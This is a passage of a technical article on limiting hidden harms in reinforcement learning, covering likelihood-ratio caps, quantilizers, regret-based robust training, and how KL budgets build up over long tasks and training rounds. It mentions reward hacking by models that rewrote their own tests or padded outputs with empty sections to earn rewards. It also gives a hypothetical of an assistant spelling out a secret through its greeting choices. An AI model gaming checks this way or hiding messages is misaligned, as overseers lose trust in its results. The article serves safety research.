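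The theorem also assumes that the greatest harm is known, that the staff's true average harm is within the limit, and that both policies can take the same actions. The kinds of tickets that arrive must also stay the same, and Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating if they don't.

The method requires the probability of each action under both policies. The company can count hand-offs and brush-offs, but it cannot calculate the probability that its staff would write a particular long reply. It would need a model of the staff as its reference, along with a record of harm from that model's own replies. The company would then face the difficulties of a learned reference again.

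After the first round of training, the record contains tickets from several policies. The exact weights then involve every possible order of the data, so Prinster and colleagues approximate the past policies as a single mixture. They also estimate $w_{\max}$ from a set of samples, which could miss a rare action with a large ratio. In the first round, a developer could avoid estimating $w_{\max}$ by using the known limit $\tau/\psi(\tau)$.

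The method cannot factor in harms that nobody labels in the record, such as leaks of customer data, when it sets the cap. But the cap still applies to leaks, so the assistant can cause at most 2.38 times the staff's average harm from them.

The guarantee covers average harm, not the outcome for any particular customer. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses related methods to limit the probability that a treatment leaves someone worse off than no treatment would.

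### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested the calibration method without a policy cap. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to nearly 5,000 medical questions, split into separate claims. They removed claims in which the model's confidence was below a threshold, to limit the share of false claims among the rest. They tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each with 25 random splits of the data. The average share of false claims stayed at or below the limit every time. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

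The second experiment used the policy cap to choose training data for a prediction model. The three datasets covered the movement of a robot arm, noise from an aircraft wing and the use of medical services. The initial policy chose typical records, and the optimized policy preferred records the model was uncertain about. The researchers labelled some records infeasible, with unusual records more likely to be labelled this way, and allowed the policy to choose infeasible records at most 20% of the time. The capped policy stayed within this limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than with the uncapped policy.

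In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters searched for high-scoring sequences in a simplified version of protein design. Each sequence had 32 tokens, and certain pairs of neighbouring tokens made it infeasible. Without a cap, more than 80% of the model's samples were soon infeasible. The cap held the infeasible share to the chosen limits, and with limits above 60% the search did slightly better than without a cap, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

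These results support the method for frequent failures that people can measure and recover from. An infeasible protein sequence wastes a test, so a limit of 60% can make sense. None of the experiments involved a harm so rare that the record might contain no examples of it.

### Regret instead of worst-case value

Standard robust training looks for the policy with the best worst-case reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, May 2026) proposes minimizing worst-case *regret* instead. Regret is how far a policy's reward falls short of the reward of the best policy for the same circumstances. If every policy would do badly under some possible reward function, the low reward alone gives no reason to prefer one policy over another.

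Their ball contains possible true rewards, not policies. The true reward of each answer may differ from the proxy, but the differences, added up over all answers to a prompt, may be at most $\delta$. The worst-case reward of a policy $q$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\delta\,\max_a q(a),$$

because the worst case takes all of $\delta$ away from the policy's most common answer. The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, and not on which answers score well. The worst-case regret is

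$$\delta+\max_a\big(r(a)-\delta\,q(a)\big)-\mathbb{E}_q[r].$$

Here the worst case adds $\delta$ to a high-scoring answer that the policy gives too rarely. The policy that minimizes this regret gives more probability to higher-scoring answers, and gives no probability to low-scoring ones until $\delta$ is large enough for them to matter.

The table applies both rules to the support desk with $\delta=4$.

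| Policy | Brush off | Fix | Pass on | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst-case reward | 33% | 33% | 33% | −0.33 | 3.67 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 58% | 33% | 8% | −0.83 | 2.17 |
| Pure maximizer | 100% | 0% | 0% | −2.00 | 3.00 |

If the proxy reward is correct, the regret policy earns 1.5 points and the worst-case-reward policy earns 1. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy does at least as well as the worst-case-reward policy whenever the true reward ranks all answers in the same order as the proxy.

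The ranking is wrong if a brush-off is really worth −1, as assumed earlier. In that case, the regret policy earns −0.25 and the worst-case-reward policy earns 0. The human staff earn 0.40, more than either, but neither formula takes their behavior into account. Minimizing regret is less conservative because it relies more on the proxy's ranking, which is risky when a hidden harm scores well on the proxy.

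The training algorithm turns the regret formula into a bonus, mainly for answers with high proxy reward and low probability under the current policy. The bonus could help a model find rare successes, but it would also encourage rare hacks with high scores. A cap discourages those hacks but also makes rare successes harder to find.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, using one reward model for training and another to score the results. The two reward models gave the same ranking in 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows the highest reward each method reached on the second reward model, measured as improvement over the starting model and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

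| Method | Best judged reward | Training reward at that point | KL from starting model, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus for one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29.1 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus spread over answers | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

Optimizing worst-case reward did worse than ordinary training, which supports the complaint that it is too conservative. The regret method beat ordinary training, but only in the version that spread the bonus over several answers and increased $\delta$ as the policy moved away from the starting model. Wang and colleagues also tuned the settings with a stronger reward model, so a developer without a better judge than the proxy might not get the same benefit.

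The distances in this experiment are much larger than the budgets compared above. Wang and colleagues tested nine methods, and each did best at between 27 and 45 nats from the starting model. Even the closest of these policies made some answer at least 670 billion times as likely as under the starting model, so a cap of 10 on whole answers would have excluded all of them. Some of that distance may come from harmless changes in wording or format, which all three measures also count.

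## Whether the guarantee survives many steps and many training rounds

A cap of 10 on a whole answer is much stricter than a cap of 10 on each of its tokens, and the difference grows with the length of the task. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on one task. Developers also train models in many rounds, and they often measure each round's distance from the previous round's policy. A limit that looks tight for one step or round can therefore allow almost any behavior by the end.

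### How distance builds up over a task

The probability of a sequence of actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before, so likelihood ratios multiply across steps. If every action at each of $H$ steps is at most $t$ times as likely as under the reference, a whole sequence can be up to $t^H$ times as likely. For $t = 1.1$ and $H = 100$, that is about 13,800 times as likely.

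Suppose the support staff move customers' accounts to a new system in 100 steps, and at each step they skip an optional check 90% of the time. A billing error goes through only if they skip all 100 checks, which happens in about one move in 37,600. An assistant that skips each check 99% of the time stays within the cap of 1.1 at every step, but it skips all 100 checks in 37% of moves.

KL divergence adds up instead of multiplying:

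$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_q\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_h\,\|\,p_h)\big],$$

where $q_h$ and $p_h$ are the two policies' action probabilities at step $h$, given everything so far, and the average runs over the histories that the optimized policy reaches. Chi-square divergence behaves like the cap, because $1+\chi^2$ multiplies when the steps are alike. The table gives the assistant's distance from the staff.

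| Measure | At each step | Over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 13,800 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.09 | 5,500 |
| KL divergence, nats | 0.071 | 7.1 |

KL looks better behaved here mainly because it is on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the cap also grows additively, from 0.095 to 9.5.

The total divergence from the reference over a task limits harm. With a budget of $K$ nats for the whole task, a policy can produce with certainty any outcome that has probability $e^{-K}$ under the reference. A coding agent that writes 100,000 tokens at an average of 0.001 nats each uses 100 nats, enough to guarantee something the reference would do once in $10^{43}$ tasks. A per-token budget therefore gives no fixed protection, because the total it allows grows with the length of the task.

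Even with a fixed total, the policy can choose where to spend it. An assistant with the same 7.1 nats could copy the staff exactly for 99 steps. At the remaining step it could always take an action that the staff take one time in 1,250, such as deleting the old account before anyone has checked the new one. Its average KL per step is still 0.071 nats, so a developer who watches only the average cannot tell the two assistants apart. (The agent in the Mixtral experiment also spent KL early, to start a pattern that cost almost nothing to continue.)

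Limiting KL separately at every step can still allow a high risk of harm over many steps. With a limit of 0.071 nats per step, the assistant can delete the account 2.8% of the time at any one step. If it has the chance at all 100 steps, it can delete the account in 94% of moves, compared with 7.7% for the staff. A cap of 1.1 on each step would limit the assistant's figure to 8.4%. A per-step cap therefore works well against harms caused by a single action, but badly against harms that need many ordinary actions in a row.

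### Quantilizing a series of decisions

MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose there are two games, and in each the reference picks a number at random between 0 and 1 and earns that many points. A quantilizer with $t=8$ in each game always picks numbers above 0.875 and earns 1.88 points in total on average. But the reference produces such a pair only one time in 64, so a harm confined to those pairs becomes 64 times as likely. A quantilizer with $t=8$ that ranks whole pairs keeps those that add up to at least 1.5. It earns only 1.67 points on average, but no pair becomes more than eight times as likely as under the reference.

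If each decision causes its own harm and doesn't affect later ones, the harms add up, and a cap of $t$ on each decision limits the total harm to $t$ times the reference's. But some harms come only from the pattern across decisions. Suppose the staff open each reply with one of two greetings, chosen at random with equal probability. A cap of 2 per reply lets an assistant choose each greeting deliberately, so over 40 replies it could spell out a 40-bit secret, a sequence the staff would produce about once in a trillion tries.

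Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completes a treatment of the case in between, where actions change later situations but harm still adds up over the situations reached. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, a model with finite lists of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The hidden cost now depends on the state, and it still averages at most $\kappa$ under the reference. The policy with the best guaranteed total then maximizes

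$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_q}[r]-\kappa\,\max_s\frac{\mu_q(s)}{\mu_p(s)},$$

where $\mu_q(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ (part of its occupancy measure). This is Carey's objective with states visited in place of actions chosen.

For example, suppose a harmful state lies three risky steps away and the staff take each step 10% of the time, so they reach it in 0.1% of tasks. A policy that can take each step up to twice as often as the staff can reach the state in up to 0.8% of tasks. If the cap instead lets the policy visit each state at most twice as often as the staff, the limit is 0.2%, even if each step looks ordinary.

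The best policy can depend on the current state alone, though unlike an ordinary optimal policy it may have to choose at random. Kosoy shows that an algorithm can find it exactly in polynomial time. But the algorithm needs the probabilities of moving between states, and it covers only harms that depend on the current state. To cover the secret in the greetings, each state would have to record the whole history. A hundred two-way choices produce about $10^{30}$ histories, which is too many even for a polynomial-time algorithm.

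Quantilizing whole sequences avoids that restriction, but long tasks can require an enormous $t$. *The murderous shortcut*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates this with an agent that builds a tower of $N$ toy bricks next to a clumsy human. At each step, the reference places a stable brick a quarter of the time and a wobbly one a quarter of the time. With probability $10^{-20}$, it presses a button that kills the human and places a stable brick. Otherwise it does nothing. The human knocks the tower over if any brick is wobbly, so wobbly bricks are usable only once the human is dead. The agent follows the reference's distribution restricted to sequences that finish the tower in $N$ steps.

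Pressing the button makes each remaining step twice as likely to go well, so the odds that a finished tower of $N$ bricks involved the button are about $4\times10^{-20}\times2^N$. The agent kills the human in 0.005% of finished 50-brick towers, 60% of 65-brick towers and 99.9% of 75-brick towers. If the human tolerated wobbly bricks, the danger would become serious only at around $10^{20}$ bricks.

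Taylor's theorem still holds in this example, but the reference finishes a 75-brick tower only about once in $10^{42}$ attempts, so $t$ is about $10^{42}$ and the bound is useless. A cap of 4 on each step works far better here. The agent could place a sound brick every time, and its chance of pressing the button over 75 steps would be at most $3\times10^{-18}$. But this cap lets the probability of a whole sequence increase by a factor of up to $4^{75}$, which no reasonable total cap would allow. On long tasks, a developer may therefore have to choose between a total cap that rules out success and a per-step cap that doesn't protect against harmful patterns of actions.

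### When each round starts from the last

If a developer uses each round's output as the next round's reference, the caps multiply. Ten rounds with a cap of 2 can make an outcome up to 1,024 times as likely as it was under the original reference. KL and chi-square limits give weaker guarantees over repeated rounds, because neither limits the largest ratio and each round can build on what the last one made common. The table shows how likely a disaster becomes if it starts with a one-in-a-million chance under the original reference and every round raises that chance as far as the ball allows.

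| Rounds | Cap 10 | Chi-square 9 | KL 2.30 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 17% | 100% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

KL divergence adds up over the steps of a task, but not over rounds of training. After two rounds of training, each with its own KL budget, the policy is 13.8 nats from the original, which is three times the sum of the two budgets.

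With a KL penalty, each round has a single optimal policy, so the effect of repeated rounds is easier to predict. Each round multiplies each response's probability weight by $e^{r/\beta}$. If every round converges, the policy after $i$ rounds is therefore the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/i$ against the original reference, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. At the support desk with $\beta\approx0.91$, the share of brush-offs rises from 9% after one round to 27% after two, 55% after three and 92% after five.

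Moving the reference can still help in practice. In the same paper's tests, resetting it worked better than keeping the original and lowering $\beta$ on the matching schedule. The paper attributes this to the reset keeping the policy near the region where the previous round found the reward model to be good. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a version of PPO with resets and a strong KL penalty comes as close as desired to the highest attainable reward, with high probability. The penalty makes optimization easier by keeping each round's policies close to that round's reference. This result is desirable if the reward is correct, but if the reward is a flawed proxy, the policy can approach the proxy's maximum despite a strong penalty in every round.

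A developer could preserve the guarantee by setting one budget for all rounds. A total cap of 10 over ten rounds leaves each round a cap of about 1.26. Alternatively, the developer could certify each new reference from its own record. The company that wants a cap of 10 and less than one disaster in a million tickets would then need another 30 million harmless tickets per round.

### What current recipes limit

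PPO and GRPO, the standard algorithms, *clip* each update. For every token they compute the ratio $\rho$ between its probability under the current policy and under the policy that generated the training data. They then maximize the average of

$$\min\big\{\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big\},$$

where $A$ measures how much better the answer scored than expected and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the stated range with the nearest end of it. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%.

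GRPO's clip resembles a likelihood-ratio cap, but the reference for the ratio keeps changing. The GRPO pseudocode in *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) replaces the old policy with the current one after each update. If each update raised a token's probability by 20%, a token with a one-in-a-million chance could become certain after 76 updates. A large gradient step can also overshoot the clip, which only removes the incentive to move the ratio past the limit.

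In GRPO, only the separate KL term can tie the policy to a fixed reference, and developers don't always use it that way. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the original GRPO work measured KL from a reference such as the fine-tuned starting model, while iterative variants can use the current policy. The paper's GRPO baseline penalizes distance from the policy that generated the latest data. Without that penalty, GRPO collapsed when the reward came only at the end of an episode.

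Many recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL term. *DAPO* (2025) argues that the restriction is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo as also dropping it. In Open-Reasoner-Zero's tests, the KL term appeared to limit growth in answer length. The developers of Skywork-OR1 found that the term pulled their model back towards the reference until its scores on a mathematics competition stopped improving.

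Other methods keep the KL term but update the reference during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with the latest policy because thousands of training steps can take a model far from where it began. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) does the same because the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the objective and updates shrink. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards shorter reasoning, uses a moving reference to prevent sudden changes that could teach a model to stop early and forget how to reason.

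A third group keeps the penalty, including Light-R1 and Logic-RL, which still improved substantially according to the survey. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without the penalty and that a $\beta$ of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. With that $\beta$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit on the likelihood ratio is $e^{10{,}000}$, so a penalty can stabilize training without giving any useful guarantee.

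Most of these reasons concern speed, stability or lost skills. *Scaling Up RL* comes closest to addressing hidden harm, since it also credits the penalty with reducing overfitting to spurious rewards.

Researchers training agents that use tools over many turns focus even less on the original reference. Lambert describes TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe omits it. Instabilities were absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and grew when they took more than ten. The main problem is drift between the policy being updated and the copy that generated the data, which may be slightly older or run on different software. Newer methods therefore exclude data on which the two disagree too much. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) excludes poorly scored answers that show too much disagreement,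 and also corrects how it estimates KL from the reference.

Lambert also argues that the KL penalty matters less now because automatically checked rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. Models can still exploit these checks, as those that rewrote their own tests did. In the visual-spatial experiments, some answers had an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, some answers had additional empty sections, which earned the reward.

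### Staying close without a penalty

Models may stay fairly close to their starting point even when nothing in the objective requires it. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. For each method, they trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested them on the new task and on unrelated skills the models already had.

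Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left the older ones almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but weakened the older skills much more, especially after training on mathematics.

The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the starting and final models on the new task. A quadratic function of KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment where a network was given a digit and could answer with any digit of the same parity. In that experiment, supervised training on the correct labels closest to the starting model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it stays close to the starting model, and that it stays close because it trains on answers the model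 already gives. An algorithm that trained the model only on its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest in KL to the starting model. If the model can represent every policy, that policy is a quantilizer that keeps only the passing answers, with $t=1/s$, where $s$ is the starting model's probability of passing.

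If the support desk's only reward were one point for closing a ticket, the result would be 95.5% fixes and 4.5% brush-offs, with $t\approx2.3$. But no one chooses this cap, and it is 10,000 on a problem that the starting model solves once in 10,000 tries. With the desk's actual rewards, training without a penalty would produce the pure maximizer, which brushes off every customer.

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a convex family of policies, but a neural network's policies may not form a convex family. Its proof also idealizes training as a series of exact projections. In the simplest case, where a model has one adjustable score per answer, ordinary gradient steps raise the scores of common passing answers faster than those of rare ones. If hacks pass more often than honest solutions, training can therefore make hacks even more dominant than the theorem predicts.

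The experiments measured lost skills rather than new harms, and a model could pass every test of its old skills and still have learned to cheat. The best predictor of forgetting was KL averaged over the starting model's answers. This is the reverse of the usual direction, and it is barely affected by new behaviour. KL in the usual direction did nearly as well in the digit experiment, where it explained 93% of the variation.

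The tendency also varies between setups. *APO* (2025) trained a model that handles images and text, and found that removing the KL penalty improved its reasoning scores at most steps. But the gap between the model and its reference widened, and the model did worse on general benchmarks than one trained with the penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models. A sample of a model's answers can show roughly how far it has moved from its reference, but will probably miss the rarest actions.
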